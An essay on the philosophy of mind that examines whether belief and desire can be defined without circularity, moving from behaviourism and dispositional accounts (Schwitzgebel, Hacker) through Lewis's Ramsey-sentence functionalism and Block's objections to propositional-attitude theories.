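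Understanding is difficult to explain without mentioning belief. A. J. Ayer suggested that believing in unicorns is partly a disposition to utter sentences with words that refer to unicorns. But words refer to things only because people use them to do so, and Chisholm denied that anyone could describe this use without intentional language. He considered Carnap's proposal about a German speaker, Karl. Roughly, the meaning of "Hund" for Karl is the condition a thing must fulfil for him to be willing to call it "Hund". If Karl mistakes a fox for a dog, he will call it "Hund", so the fox fulfils the condition. Since Karl is usually right, one might count only the condition that things fulfil more often than not when he uses a word. But if this is the only fox he ever meets, it doesn't fulfil the condition for his word "Fuchs", although "Fuchs" means fox. The obvious repair is to say that Karl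 must believe that a thing fulfils the condition, and Carnap later conceded that reference should be defined in terms of belief.

Creatures without language are also a problem for defining belief by assent. According to Hacker, in *Of the Ontology of Belief*, small children and higher animals can believe that things are so, although they cannot believe statements or rumours. A dog waiting behind the front door may believe that its owner is outside. A defender of the definition can deny that the dog believes this, or say that "belief" means something different when we apply it to dogs. Neither reply is attractive, since we explain the dog's waiting in much the same way as we would a person's.

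### Pains and wishes that never show

In 1963 Hilary Putnam imagined a society of "super-spartans", who feel pain but show none of the usual signs of it, except perhaps that they avoid what causes it. A behaviourist can reply that their resolve is a mask. They would wince and groan if they stopped wanting to hide their pain, just as a wrapped vase would break if dropped without its packaging. The reply is fair, but it describes the mask as a desire, so only someone who can define desire independently can use it. The super-spartans show that the connection between pain and behaviour depends on what the sufferer wants, not that there is no connection.

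Galen Strawson's "weather watchers" have beliefs and desires about the weather but are by nature incapable of acting on them. Milligan (2007) reports in *Whimsical Desires* that, for Strawson, they are not disposed to act even if they would act if they were built differently, because the conditions for triggering a disposition cannot include turning something into an agent. Otherwise a heap of the chemicals in Milligan's body would be disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan and Isolde*, because it would applaud if someone arranged it into Milligan.

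Strawson also thinks that ordinary people have desires without any disposition to act. Ann may want the sun to shine tomorrow, or want her grandmother to have had a happy childhood. A sceptic might object that some of these are just idle thoughts about what would be nice, not desires. Milligan answers with the example of a man whose close friend has written a paper arguing that a strange substance on a distant planet is H2O. The man badly wants his friend to be right, so he wants the substance to be H2O, although he has no interest in the planet and can do nothing to change what the substance is. Caring about his friend gives the desire what Milligan calls a "borrowed seriousness".

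The dispositionalist may reply that the man would act if he believed that some action would help, but the definition then refers to a belief again. Milligan also thinks that this reply attributes dispositions too readily. If Gandhi would have attempted mass murder on coming to believe that it was desirable, he would count as having been disposed to it. Milligan therefore refuses to count changes in what someone finds desirable, or in which actions she thinks would achieve a desired result, as triggers.

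The second restriction seems too strict. If Ann wants an umbrella and learns that the corner shop sells them, she will go there. It is natural to say that she was already disposed to go if she heard about the shop, but Milligan has to say that she was only disposed to acquire a disposition. Unlike Gandhi, who would have had to change his values, Ann only learns where the umbrellas are. Even on a looser rule, Strawson has a good case when the desire is about the past. To find a corresponding disposition to act, we would have to imagine Ann believing that she could change her grandmother's childhood, which tells us very little about what she is disposed to do now.

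Strawson argues against the view that desire requires a disposition to public behaviour. His examples are much weaker against a view that also counts dispositions to feel. Ann would be glad to read in an old letter that her grandmother had been happy, and the man would be delighted if astronomers confirmed his friend's theory. Weather watchers can be disappointed by a cloudy morning.

### Matching a stereotype

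Eric Schwitzgebel builds his account of belief on dispositions of this wider kind. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* he begins with traits such as being hot-tempered. People associate this trait with a cluster of dispositions, which he calls a dispositional stereotype, including getting angry at small provocations, cooling off slowly after a fight and quickly feeling frustrated. To be hot-tempered is just to match this stereotype well enough, and he thinks that to believe something is likewise to match the stereotype for that belief.

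The stereotype for believing that it is raining includes dispositions to act, such as telling people to take a coat. It also includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised on finding the pavement dry, and to enter other mental states, such as concluding that the washing is getting wet. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for the belief. Nobody need have a list of these dispositions in their head, since people could say what to expect of someone who believed that Ed's bowling ball was full of custard, even if nobody had ever considered that belief.

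All these dispositions hold only if other things are equal. If Ann says nothing about the rain because a gunman has told her to keep quiet, or because she has fainted, her silence doesn't count against her having the belief. If she denies that it is raining, without lying or misunderstanding the question, her denial does count against it. Schwitzgebel doubts that any rule could separate the excuses from the real exceptions. He compares claims about these dispositions to the claim that rivers wear away their outer banks at a bend, which people can use without listing everything that might prevent the erosion. This is a reasonable answer for someone who wants to describe believers, but it would not satisfy someone who hoped to replace the word "believes" with other words.

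The account works best for people who neither clearly believe something nor clearly fail to. For example, Geraldine's teenage son smokes marijuana. She sincerely tells a friend that he has no such problem, and defends him when her husband worries. Yet she is suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and in some moods she would tell her therapist that he smokes. Calling her sixty per cent confident would be misleading, because she is quite sure on some occasions that he smokes and quite sure on others that he doesn't. Schwitzgebel says that once we have described all her dispositions, there is no further question about what she really believes.

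How close a match has to be depends on the context. A child revising for a history test has learnt that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, but she isn't sure whether they were religious refugees or warriors. We might say she believes they landed there in 1620 if we want to know how she will do in a quiz on dates, but hesitate to say so otherwise. Schwitzgebel adds that her mental state stays the same, and only the best way of describing it varies.

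Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, extends the account to desire. He describes a young neighbour, Ethan, who owned an expensive pickup truck but said that he could not afford a four-year university. If Ethan generally lived as if the truck mattered more, then believing that it is more important than university, valuing it more and wanting it more are almost the same condition, differing slightly in which dispositions are central. On this account, there can be no sharp boundary between belief and desire. This is surprising because philosophers usually treat them as very different kinds of state, and that difference is what made the circle so hard to break.

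Schwitzgebel does not try to break the circle. The stereotype for Ann's belief includes conclusions she would draw and things she would do if she wanted to stay dry. He says that mentioning other beliefs is circular only for someone who hopes to reduce all talk of belief to something else, and he accepts Chisholm's argument that belief cannot be reduced to behaviour alone. But the stereotype is a stereotype of believing, so we have to understand what believing is to know which stereotype to consult. He offers a good way to decide whether Ann has a particular belief, but not an analysis of belief in the strict sense.

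### Hacker's objections

Hacker thinks that belief is neither a mental state nor a disposition. His examples of mental states are moods, such as cheerfulness and anxiety, and states of attention, such as concentration. These end when a person falls asleep, and a visitor can interrupt them. But someone can believe for twenty years that virtue is better than pleasure without sleep interrupting the belief each night. Nobody answers "What state is she in today?" with "She is in a state of believing that it will rain." Belief is therefore unlike a mood, but philosophers who call belief a state usually mean something broader by the word and could accept everything Hacker says about moods.

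He has a similar argument about dispositions. Irascibility is part of someone's temperament, so it must be fairly general and long-lasting. Ann can believe for a few seconds that her train leaves at 12.53, but she cannot be irascible for a few seconds. He also holds that a person cannot be irritable by nature without ever getting irritated, though a vase can be fragile without ever breaking. If we know that a man is irascible, we know what he is liable to do, but we can know that he believes it will rain without knowing whether he will take an umbrella, stay at home or leave the deckchairs out.

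A dispositionalist can agree that belief is not a trait of temperament and call it a tendency in a looser sense. Hacker then asks what it is a tendency to do. The usual answer is that someone who believes that it is raining tends to act as if it were raining. Hacker thinks we can understand this only as "acting as if she believed that it was raining", which makes the answer circular. A tendency to act as if something were true is also not enough for belief. Foxes act as if protein were nutritious, but it would be absurd to say that they believe it. Under Stalin, people had good reason to act as if he were benevolent even when they knew he was not. Schwitzgebel can deal with the second example, because someone who is only pretending lacks the private thoughts and feelings in the stereotype.

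Hacker's point that a believer is either right or wrong is harder to answer. If Ann believes that it is raining and it isn't, she is mistaken, but she need not be mistaken if she merely tends to behave as if it were raining. For the same reason, "I believe that it is raining, but it isn't" sounds like a contradiction, while "I tend to behave as if it were raining, but it isn't" only calls for an explanation. Schwitzgebel identifies each stereotype by a that-clause, which already specifies when the belief would be true. He is entitled to do this because he isn't attempting a reduction, but he therefore takes for granted that beliefs can be true or false.

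Hacker also objects that dispositionalists get the explanation backwards. Ann is inclined to take an umbrella because she believes it is raining, so her belief cannot consist in that inclination. A dispositionalist might answer that we also say a glass broke because it was fragile. But "because she is irascible" explains an outburst as typical of Ann, whereas "because she believes it is raining" gives what she took to be her reason. Hacker offers no replacement definition. He doubts that belief belongs to any helpful general category, and recommends studying how people use the word. Ann might say "I believe it's raining" to show that her evidence doesn't rule out its being dry, rather than to report that she feels unsure.

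### Whether there is something underneath

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, object that Schwitzgebel describes the effects of belief and leaves out their cause. They hold that believing something is standing in a certain relation to a mental representation, which has a structure rather like a sentence's. On their view, Geraldine may have stored two conflicting beliefs in separate parts of her memory, and her situation determines which one she uses. If so, we would be unsure what to say about her because the story tells us so little. A psychologist might find a definite answer by testing which memories she could reach and when.

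Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's evidence includes an old experiment with playing cards. People told to pick out the spades and clubs work faster and make fewer mistakes than people told to pick out the non-diamonds and non-hearts, although these are the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain this by the structure of what the sorters believe about their task. The second group's belief contains negations, so comparing each card with it takes extra work. A dispositionalist can say that these sorters are disposed to be slow, but that just restates the result. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also argue that a disposition needs some event to set it off, as a fragile glass needs a blow, and that for belief the best candidate is the activation of a representation.

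Schwitzgebel accepts the word "superficial" and defends it with the example of Andi, an imaginary woman. A future brain scanner finds a sentence stored in her head that means "giraffes are born six feet tall". But she would say that newborn giraffes are about three feet tall, and would be astonished if a zookeeper told her they were six. It seems wrong to say that she believes the stored sentence. He also imagines aliens who trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum and feel pleased when they succeed. We would naturally say that they value molybdenum more, without knowing anything about their insides. But many people have the intuition that the insides do matter in Ned Block's example of a machine that finds every reply in a stored table, although nobody need suppose that such a machine feels anything.

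Part of this disagreement comes from confusing our concept of belief with the state it picks out, the kind of distinction Alston illustrated with electric current. Andi's case suggests that we would not call something a belief if it had none of the usual effects. The card experiment suggests that, in people, structured representations help to produce those effects. Both could be true. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum concede that everyday talk of belief may be superficial, and they look to cognitive science to discover what belief itself is. If they are right about what it discovers, Ann's belief is a stored representation, but her friends could have known what they meant by "Ann believes that it is raining" without having heard of stored representations.

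## Defining belief and desire together by their causal roles

Behaviourists could not define either belief or desire without mentioning the other. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, defines both at once, using a method he adapted from the philosopher Frank Ramsey.

David Lewis introduces this kind of definition with a story about a country-house murder. A detective tells the assembled guests that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and X met Z in the billiard room and gave Z a lead pipe. The guests have never heard these names, but by the end of the story they know what the names mean. X is whoever did what X does in the story. The story describes X partly by what he gave Z, and Z partly by what he got from X, yet nobody objects that this is circular. If the guests learn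 that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did all this, and that no other three people did, they have to conclude that Plum is X.

### A toy theory

Suppose that everything people knew about minds came to three claims:

1. Seeing rain causes B.
2. Getting chilled causes D.
3. B and D together cause taking an umbrella.

"B" is meant to be the belief that it is raining and "D" the desire to stay dry, but those descriptions don't appear in the theory. Lewis would call "B" and "D" T-terms, because the theory introduces them. All the other words, including "causes", are O-terms, which people already understood. The O stands for "old" or "original", not "observational".

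The first step is to join the three claims into one long sentence, T(B, D). The second is to replace the two names by variables, which gives T(x, y): seeing rain causes x, getting chilled causes y, and x and y together cause taking an umbrella. This is not yet true or false, because it doesn't say what x and y are. The third step is to put "there are" in front:

∃x ∃y T(x, y)

The theory's Ramsey sentence is "There are two states such that seeing rain causes the first, getting chilled causes the second, and the two together cause taking an umbrella." It has the same consequences as the original theory for rain, chills and umbrellas, but it does not contain the names "B" and "D".

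The last step is to define the names. Lewis adds the requirement that only one pair of states fits the description, and then B is the first state of that pair and D is the second. Applied to Ann, and leaving out the requirement of uniqueness, the definition is this:

Ann believes that it is raining if and only if there are states x and y such that seeing rain causes x, getting chilled causes y, x and y together cause taking an umbrella, and Ann is in x.

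The definition of wanting to stay dry is the same except that it ends "and Ann is in y". Neither definition uses the word "believes" or "wants" on its right-hand side, so neither is circular. The definition of the belief still requires a second state, but identifies it only by its causes and effects. If Ann enjoys getting wet, she can be in x without being in y, and the definition correctly implies that she believes it is raining even though she leaves the umbrella at home.

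Daniel Dennett answers the charge of circularity differently, in a passage that Klempner (1997) quotes and endorses in *A Defense of Intentional Realism*. Dennett holds that to believe something is to be disposed to behave as it would be rational to behave, given one's other beliefs and desires. He admits that this looks circular but compares it to chemistry, where any account of one element's valence has to mention the valences of others. The system of valences still has content because it yields testable predictions. The comparison shows that interlocking definitions need not be empty, but Dennett's account would not satisfy anyone who wants an analysis in the strict sense, because belief and desire still appear on both sides of the definition, a problem that Lewis's method avoids.

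It also goes beyond behaviourism. An umbrella stand could have a single detector that reacts only to rain and cold together and then hands out an umbrella. It would respond as the toy theory predicts for someone who is chilled and looking at rain. But rain alone would put it into no new state, so nothing in it would fit the description of x. Block makes the general point in *Troubles with Functionalism* that a system can have all the right responses to inputs and still lack the internal states that such a definition requires. He adds in a note that if behaviourism is just the view that mental terms can be defined in non-mental ones, this theory is a version of it.

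### Which theory to use

The toy theory's three claims are far too few to single out the belief. When Ann looks out of the window, the rain first produces a visual impression and then the belief. Both help cause her to take the umbrella, so the theory fits either one. A fuller theory would distinguish them by adding, for example, that being told about the rain also causes B and that B usually lasts after Ann shuts her eyes.

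Lewis takes his theory from common sense. He would collect all the platitudes about how mental states, stimuli and movements affect one another that everyone knows, and knows that everyone else knows. A few may be wrong, so he requires only that most hold. If the detective says that Y went to the attic at 11.17, when it was really 11.37, his guests can still work out who Y is. But if he has made the whole story up, there is no X, Y or Z. Similarly, if the platitudes were nearly all false, there would be no beliefs or desires.

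Lewis calls it a myth that someone introduced the word "belief" as the detective introduced "X". His hypothesis is only that mental words mean what they would mean if the myth were true. As evidence, he points out that the platitudes seem true by definition, which would also explain why so many philosophers have found behaviourism plausible. This evidence is rather weak, since a platitude might seem undeniable just because it is familiar.

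Others would take the theory from scientific psychology. Block objects by imagining Martians who read our novels, watch our films and study our philosophy journals, as we do theirs. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work quite differently from ours, as if one kind of mind had been designed to use less memory and the other less computation, or one to use many rules of inference and few axioms and the other the reverse. If believing requires having the states that human psychology describes, the Martians believe nothing, although they seem to think and enjoy things as much as we do. Block considers a psychology general enough to cover both species, but doubts that anyone can yet say whether one is possible. Common sense is in any case the better source for analysing the concept of belief, because people had the concept long before there were psychologists.

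### The role and the state that fills it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines functionalism as the view that something is a certain type of mental state because of the role it plays in a system, not because of what it is made of. Functionalists disagree about whether the mental state is the thing that fills the role or the condition of having something that fills it.

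Lewis thinks a belief is the state that fills the causal role. By definition, the belief that it is raining is whatever state has certain causes and effects. If physiologists discover that a certain neural state has those causes and effects, it follows that the belief is that neural state, just as the guests had to conclude that Plum was X. Many philosophers had thought instead that identifying the two would be an extra step, which scientists might take for the sake of simplicity. D. M. Armstrong held a view similar to Lewis's and described a mental state as primarily a state "apt for bringing about a certain sort of behaviour". For both, the concept of belief is relational but the belief itself need not be, as with the electric current in Alston's example.

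Hilary Putnam took the other view, which Block explains with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents. The machine has two states. In the first, a dime gets you a Coke and the machine stays as it is, while a nickel gets you nothing and moves it into the second state. In the second, a nickel gets you a Coke, a dime gets you a Coke and a nickel change, and either coin returns the machine to the first state. On Putnam's view, being in the first state is just being in some condition that is related in this way to coins, Cokes and the other state. A machine that keeps track of the nickel with a lever can therefore be in the same state as one that uses an electrical circuit. Putnam proposed that mental states are states of this kind in a much more complicated system.

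Suppose a Martian has hydraulic tubes where Ann has neurons, and some state of the tubes plays the causal role of the belief that it is raining. Lewis and Putnam can agree that Ann and the Martian both believe it is raining. Putnam holds that they are in the same state, while for Lewis "the belief that it is raining" may refer to one state in Ann and another in the Martian, much as "the mayor" refers to different people in different towns.

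The best argument for Putnam's view is the difficulty of finding anything physical that all possible believers share. Block points out that things made of different materials can still share a physical property, as wood and metal at the same temperature share the same average molecular kinetic energy. But it is hard to think of a comparable property that every possible Coke machine has in its first state and that nothing else has. Lewis doesn't need such a property, because he lets different states play the role in different believers. However, he can only say that Ann and the Martian have in common that each has some state that plays the role, and having such a state is what Putnam calls the belief.

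Lewis's view makes it easier to see how beliefs cause behaviour. Lewis takes Ann's belief to be a neural state, which can move her arm. Putnam takes it to be the condition of having some state that tends, with others, to move her arm, and it is unclear what this condition could contribute that the neural state does not. Both sides can agree that the neural state and the condition exist, so they are largely disagreeing about which one to call the belief.

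It is less clear whether beliefs defined in this way are intrinsic. Lewis leaves open whether we should ask what fills the role in general, in a particular species or in a particular person. If we ask about the species, a duplicate of Ann that belonged to a different species might be in the same neural state without believing that it is raining, because some other state fills the role in most members of that species. Ann's belief would then depend partly on other members of her species.

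### Leaving out the inputs and outputs

The definitions of B and D no longer use mental names, but they still mention rain, chills and umbrellas. We could try to remove these too and describe a mind entirely by the pattern of relations among its parts. But a problem arises even if we drop only the claims about seeing rain and getting chilled. We are left with two states that together cause taking an umbrella, and we can't tell which is the belief and which is the desire.

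Newman's (1928) objection to Bertrand Russell shows what goes wrong if we remove everything. In *The Analysis of Matter*, Russell claimed that we can know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, Newman explains structure with a map of who knows whom. Each dot stands for a person, and a line joins two dots if those people are acquainted. The dots and the people have the same structure, although dots are nothing like people and lines are nothing like acquaintance. Newman objects that we say almost nothing if we say only that some relation or other gives the world a certain structure, because any large enough collection of things can be arranged to have that structure.

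The toy theory involves five items: seeing rain, getting chilled, B, D and taking an umbrella. If we replace all five by variables, and "causes" as well, the theory reduces to the claim that there are five things, one relation that links the first to the third and the second to the fourth, and another that links the third and fourth together to the fifth. Five spoons in a drawer satisfy this description, and the third spoon would then be the belief that it is raining. This is because we can put the spoons in any order and define the two relations as holding between exactly the spoons that the description requires.

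Newman considers the objection that these aren't real relations because we made them up by listing which spoons they link. He describes four objects named *a*, *α*, *β* and *γ*. Suppose we need a relation that links *a* to each of the others but doesn't link the others to one another. We could list the pairs, but we could also use the relation of having names from different alphabets, which is trivial but not merely a list. Requiring the relation to be important doesn't help, because if all we know about two relations is which things they link, and they link the same things, we can't tell which is more important.

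Newman concluded that Russell would have to admit that we know more than the structure of at least one relation, such as one event's being next to another in a causal order. Lewis's definition already meets this demand because it keeps the word "causes". The spoons do not satisfy the definition, since they do not cause one another to do anything. To use Newman's argument against Lewis, a critic would first have to replace "causes" with a variable, and Lewis has no reason to allow this.

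A definition that keeps the word "causes" but drops the rain and the umbrella is still too weak. The toy theory would then be that one thing causes a second, a third causes a fourth, and the second and fourth together cause a fifth. A safe with two locks fits this description. Turning each key draws back a bolt, and the door opens when both bolts are back. One bolt would be a belief and the other a desire. A full theory of the mind would have thousands of clauses, and no safe would fit it by accident, but something else might be designed to fit it. Block imagines a wealthy sheik who takes control of the Bolivian economy and arranges its finances to match his own psychology. He chooses economic quantities, however odd, to correspond to his inputs, outputs and mental states. One might be the fifth time derivative of the balance of payments. If a definition requires only that there be some inputs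 and outputs, causally related in the right way, Bolivia's economy would have the sheik's beliefs.

Block is certain that no economy could have mental states, however anyone rearranged it. A determined functionalist might disagree, but even she would have trouble saying which of the economy's states was the belief that it is raining, since none of them need have anything to do with rain.

### Block's dilemma

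So the definition has to describe the inputs and outputs. Armstrong insisted, in a passage that Block quotes, that a definition of mental states may mention only "physical behaviour". "Behaviour proper" already involves a mind, so using it would make the definition circular. The toy theory does not yet meet this standard, because seeing is a mental state and taking an umbrella is something people do on purpose. It should instead describe light from falling raindrops entering Ann's open eyes, and her fingers closing around a handle and her arm rising.

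But a snake-like creature has no fingers, and Block sees no reason why it could not have a mind. Other creatures might communicate and move things by emitting strong magnetic fields. If we describe the inputs and outputs as nerve impulses instead, we rule out any machine without nerves. Block calls a theory "chauvinist" if it denies mental states to things that have them, and "liberal" if it attributes them to things that don't. His dilemma is that specific descriptions of inputs and outputs make a theory chauvinist, whereas loose ones make it liberal enough to attribute mental states to the Bolivian economy.

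Functionalists could respond by listing a different set of inputs and outputs for each species. Block objects that the list might be infinite, would leave out creatures that could exist but don't, and would not tell us what all these creatures have in common. Functionalists themselves reject this species-by-species approach when their opponents identify pain with one brain state in humans, another in octopuses, and so on.

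Block also argues that no physical description of inputs and outputs could be at the right level. Someone might be so badly burned in a fire that they could communicate only through the electrical activity of their brain. An exciting thought would produce a pattern that friends read as a dot in Morse code, and a dull thought would produce a dash. The friends might reply by stimulating the person's brain to produce long and short afterimages. Functionalists say that no physical description fits the inner states of all possible minds and nothing else. If they are right, Block argues, the same must be true of inputs and outputs, since the physical states that underlie thoughts can also be part of the means of input and output.

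He claims only that functionalists now need to supply a description that works, not that this refutes functionalism. They might try describing outputs by their results, such as whatever puts something waterproof between the creature and the rain. This would cover Ann, the snake and the creature with magnetic fields. It covers the burned patient less well, because he can stay dry only by getting someone else to hold the umbrella, and it is hard to explain how he does that without mentioning what his thoughts mean to his friends.

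Block also doubts that the right causal roles are enough for a mind, even with human inputs and outputs. He imagines a body like yours whose head contains a crowd of little men. Each watches for one combination of a light and a card on a noticeboard, then presses a button and changes the card. Together they reproduce every step of a machine table that describes you. Block finds it bizarre to suppose that this system would feel anything. But he accepts that the example would give us no reason to deny that the system had beliefs if the little men reproduced the processes that scientific psychology describes, and not just those that common sense describes.

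### Adding what is believed

So far, the definition of B includes that seeing rain causes it, but not that B is a belief that it is raining or that it would be false on a dry day. The sound of the neighbour's garden hose can also put Ann into B. We want to say that she is then mistaken, but from the toy theory we can conclude only that B sometimes has a different cause.

There are also too many beliefs for each to have its own letter. We would need one for snow, another for hail and another for every proposition anyone could believe, each with its own list of causes and effects. Such a theory would be endless and would miss what the beliefs have in common. In *Beliefs as Mental Sentences*, Stich gives the example of Maggie, who believes that all Italians love pasta. On learning that everyone at Sven's party is Italian, she will probably come to believe that everyone there loves pasta. Sven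 wants to visit New Zealand and believes that he needs a visa to do so, which will probably make him want a visa. Nobody learns separate laws about pasta and visas. People seem to rely on general rules such as these:

- For every p and q, someone who believes that p, and believes that if p then q, tends to believe that q.
- For every q and every action A, someone who wants q, and believes that doing A is necessary for q, tends to want to do A.

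Lewis saw the need for such rules and dealt with it in a note. He says there is one state of belief, which relates people to propositions (roughly, the things people believe), instead of a separate state for every belief. He compares it to temperature in degrees centigrade, which relates objects to numbers. We know how to tell which number goes with which object, but Lewis does not explain in the note what makes a state of Ann's brain relate her to the proposition that it is raining instead of the one that it is snowing.

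Hartry Field proposed in 1978 that believing has two parts. Ann believes that it is raining if she stands in a certain relation to a sentence in her brain and the sentence means that it is raining. The relation can be defined by its causal role, including how the brain stores such sentences, draws conclusions from them and uses them in action. The sentence's meaning needs a separate theory of what each inner word refers to and how the truth of a sentence depends on its words. The theory might explain reference by tracing the causal connections between a word and things in the world. A limited stock of inner words can therefore give Ann an unlimited number of possible beliefs, since the meaning of each sentence depends on the words in it.

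Klempner explains that Jerry Fodor's account has the same two parts. Philosophers often picture it as a "belief box" and a "desire box" in the head. The same inner sentence can go into either box, depending on what it does. To show that the idea is at least intelligible, Stich imagines a tiny screen in his head that displays a sentence for everything he believes. If a surgeon could remove the screen without affecting his thoughts or behaviour, the sentences would be only a record of his beliefs. They would be better candidates for what he believes if covering "Sven is an Italian" stopped him from concluding that Sven loves pasta.

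Brian Loar, in *Mind and Meaning* (1981), tried to do without inner sentences. He used propositions to label causal roles systematically, somewhat as numbers label temperatures. A simplified version replaces "there are states x and y" in the Ramsey sentence with "there is a way of assigning a state to each proposition that makes the general rules true". For example, the state assigned to p and the state assigned to "if p then q" must together tend to cause the state assigned to q. Ann believes that it is raining if she is in the state assigned to that proposition. On this account, the state need not have parts that correspond to words.

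The rules of inference alone would not determine the right assignment. If we swapped rain and snow throughout, every inference would still follow the rules. This is a smaller version of Newman's problem, and the inputs again help to solve it, since seeing rain must cause the state assigned to rain. That works less well for beliefs about electrons or ancient Rome, which Ann cannot check by looking. Loar therefore treated the truth of beliefs as a further question, connected with how reliably they indicate what the world is like. Field also needed a further theory, because he did not think that an inner sentence's role in reasoning determines what it refers to.

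According to Stalnaker's *Lewis on Intentionality* (2004), Lewis's own method of assigning contents is roughly to choose, from the interpretations that meet certain other conditions, the one that comes closest to making a person's total theory of the world true. Stalnaker sees a tension between this method and Lewis's refusal to explain thought in terms of language. The method seems to need a theory to interpret, and it is hard to see what an uninterpreted theory could be other than something like a set of sentences.

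Replacing names by variables in general rules is also complicated by people's beliefs about their own mental states. Ann may believe that she wants to stay dry, so the word "wants" occurs inside a description of what she believes. If we replace it there by a variable, we risk changing what she believes, since she is thinking about wanting, not about whatever state fills a certain role. In *Functionalism and Self-Consciousness*, McCullagh discusses George Bealer's claim that such cases refute functionalism. McCullagh's solution requires that a self-conscious creature identify her own states by roles that states could also play in simpler creatures. For instance, we might first define wanting by its role in an animal that never thinks about its own mind, and then say that Ann believes that she is in a state with that role.

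### Whether desire differs from belief in what it represents

All these accounts assume that Ann's belief that she will stay dry and her desire to stay dry can have the same content and differ only in their roles. Pearce (2016), in *A Pure Representationalist Account of Belief and Desire*, rejects this assumption. He thinks the two states differ only in what they represent. On his view, a state is a desire for a job because it represents getting the job as rewarding, not because of its effects. He argues that this better explains how desires give us reasons to act. It also helps explain how Ann can find out whether she wants a job by thinking about the job instead of examining her own mind. He connects the view with neuroscience research on how brains represent rewards when animals learn to pursue goals.

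However, Ann might read in a review that an opera is deeply rewarding and believe it, yet have no desire to go. Her belief seems to represent the opera as rewarding, so Pearce has to find some further difference between the content of her belief and that of a desire. He also deliberately leaves open what makes a state represent one thing rather than another. If a brain state represents a reward because of how it guides learning and choice, then its causal role still makes it a desire, by giving it its content.

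## Whether believing and wanting are relations to an object

To say which belief Ann has, causal-role theorists pair her with a proposition or an inner sentence. It is tempting to conclude that believing just is a relation between a person and something else, as owning is a relation between Ann and her umbrella. The best reason to think so comes from the way people reason with reports of belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several inferences of this kind about Galileo, and they work equally well for Ann and Ben:

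- Ann believes that it is raining. So Ann believes something.
- Ann believes that it is raining, and so does Ben. So there is something they both believe.
- Ann believes everything Ben says, and Ben says that it is raining. So Ann believes that it is raining.

From "Ann believes that it is raining" and "Ben believes that it is raining", we can infer that there is something they both believe. If we write the first premise as B(a, p), with *a* for Ann and *p* for what she believes, and use *b* for Ben, the inference goes from B(a, p) and B(b, p) to ∃x(B(a, x) & B(b, x)). "Ann owns the house and Ben owns the house, so there is something they both own" has the same form. If the two inferences are valid for the same reason, believing relates people to things, as owning does.

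If Ann believes that it is raining, and it is raining, then she believes something true, so the thing she believes must be capable of being true. It can't be an English sentence, because someone who speaks only Portuguese can believe it too. Gottlob Frege, and Bertrand Russell in some of his writings, concluded that people believe propositions, which are neither physical nor mental and exist whether or not anyone thinks of them. On this view, if Ben is afraid that it is raining, he stands in a different relation to the same proposition that Ann believes. Stephen Schiffer calls this the face-value theory, because it takes the wording of reports such as "Ann believes that it is raining" at face value.

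### Objects that need not exist

Ann can't own an umbrella unless there is an umbrella that she owns, but she can look for one in the hall when there are none there. Brentano wrote in 1874 that every mental phenomenon contains an object within itself, so that in love something is loved and in desire something is desired. By 1911 he doubted that this made thinking a relation. In an appendix quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that if one thing is larger than another, or causes another, both must exist. When someone thinks of something, only the thinker has to exist. If Ann correctly denies that there are ghosts, there are no ghosts for her to be related to. Brentano suggested calling thinking "quasi-relational" instead.

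Chisholm turned the point into tests for sentences. By the first test, a simple sentence containing a name or description is intentional if neither it nor its denial implies that there is, or that there isn't, anything the name or description applies to. "Diogenes looked for an honest man" passes, because he could have looked, or not looked, whether or not there were any honest men. "Diogenes sits in his tub" fails, because it implies that there is a tub. The second test, which James's belief about tigers passed, applies to sentences with that-clauses and similar constructions. It requires that neither the sentence nor its denial implies that the clause is true or that it is false. This excludes "He succeeded in visiting India", which implies that he went, and "He is able to visit India", whose denial implies that he doesn't go.

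By Chisholm's third test, a true sentence is intentional if replacing a name or description in it with another that picks out the same thing can make it false. In 1944 most people knew that Eisenhower was in command. Eisenhower was the man who would succeed Truman, but people did not know then that the man who would succeed Truman was in command. A sentence needs to pass only one of Chisholm's tests to count as intentional. "Ann knows that it is raining" fails the second, since it implies that it is raining, but it passes the third.

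Some sentences that have nothing to do with minds also pass the tests. Chisholm mentions "Some lizards look like dragons", which does not imply that there are any dragons. Sentences about necessity pass the third test too. Eight is necessarily greater than seven, and eight is the number of planets, but there might have been only six planets. So the tests are not a reliable mark of the mental, but they do show that believing is unlike an ordinary relation such as kicking. If Jacques Chirac kicked Lionel Jospin, and Jospin was the French prime minister, then Chirac kicked the French prime minister. But Ava, in the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, believes that Hesperus is shining and does not believe that Phosphorus is shining, because she doesn't know that both are names for Venus. If her belief were simply a relation to the planet and to shining, she would have both beliefs or neither. Some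 philosophers, including Nathan Salmon, accept that consequence, so they have to say that Ava believes that Phosphorus is shining even though she would sincerely deny it.

The ambiguity of "Ann wants an umbrella" is a further difficulty. W. V. Quine's example was "I want a sloop" (a kind of sailing boat), said by someone who may want only what he called relief from slooplessness. The two readings differ in where "there is" goes:

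- There is an x such that x is a sloop and Quine wants x.
- Quine wants there to be an x such that x is a sloop and Quine has x.

Quine called the first reading relational and the second notional. On the notional reading, someone who wants a sloop is not related to any particular sloop, even if the harbour is full of them.

### Missing goals

We might still find a relation to a real object in what people do to get what they want. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) tried to define purpose along these lines in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. They ignored an object's inner structure and considered only its input (outside events that modify it) and its output (the changes it produces around it). Roughly, they counted behaviour as purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards a final condition in which the behaving thing reaches a definite relation in space or time to another object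 or event. A torpedo that homes in on a ship is an example, because signals from the ship keep correcting its course. Applied to Ann, the idea would be that she wants her umbrella if she moves in ways that tend to end with her holding it.

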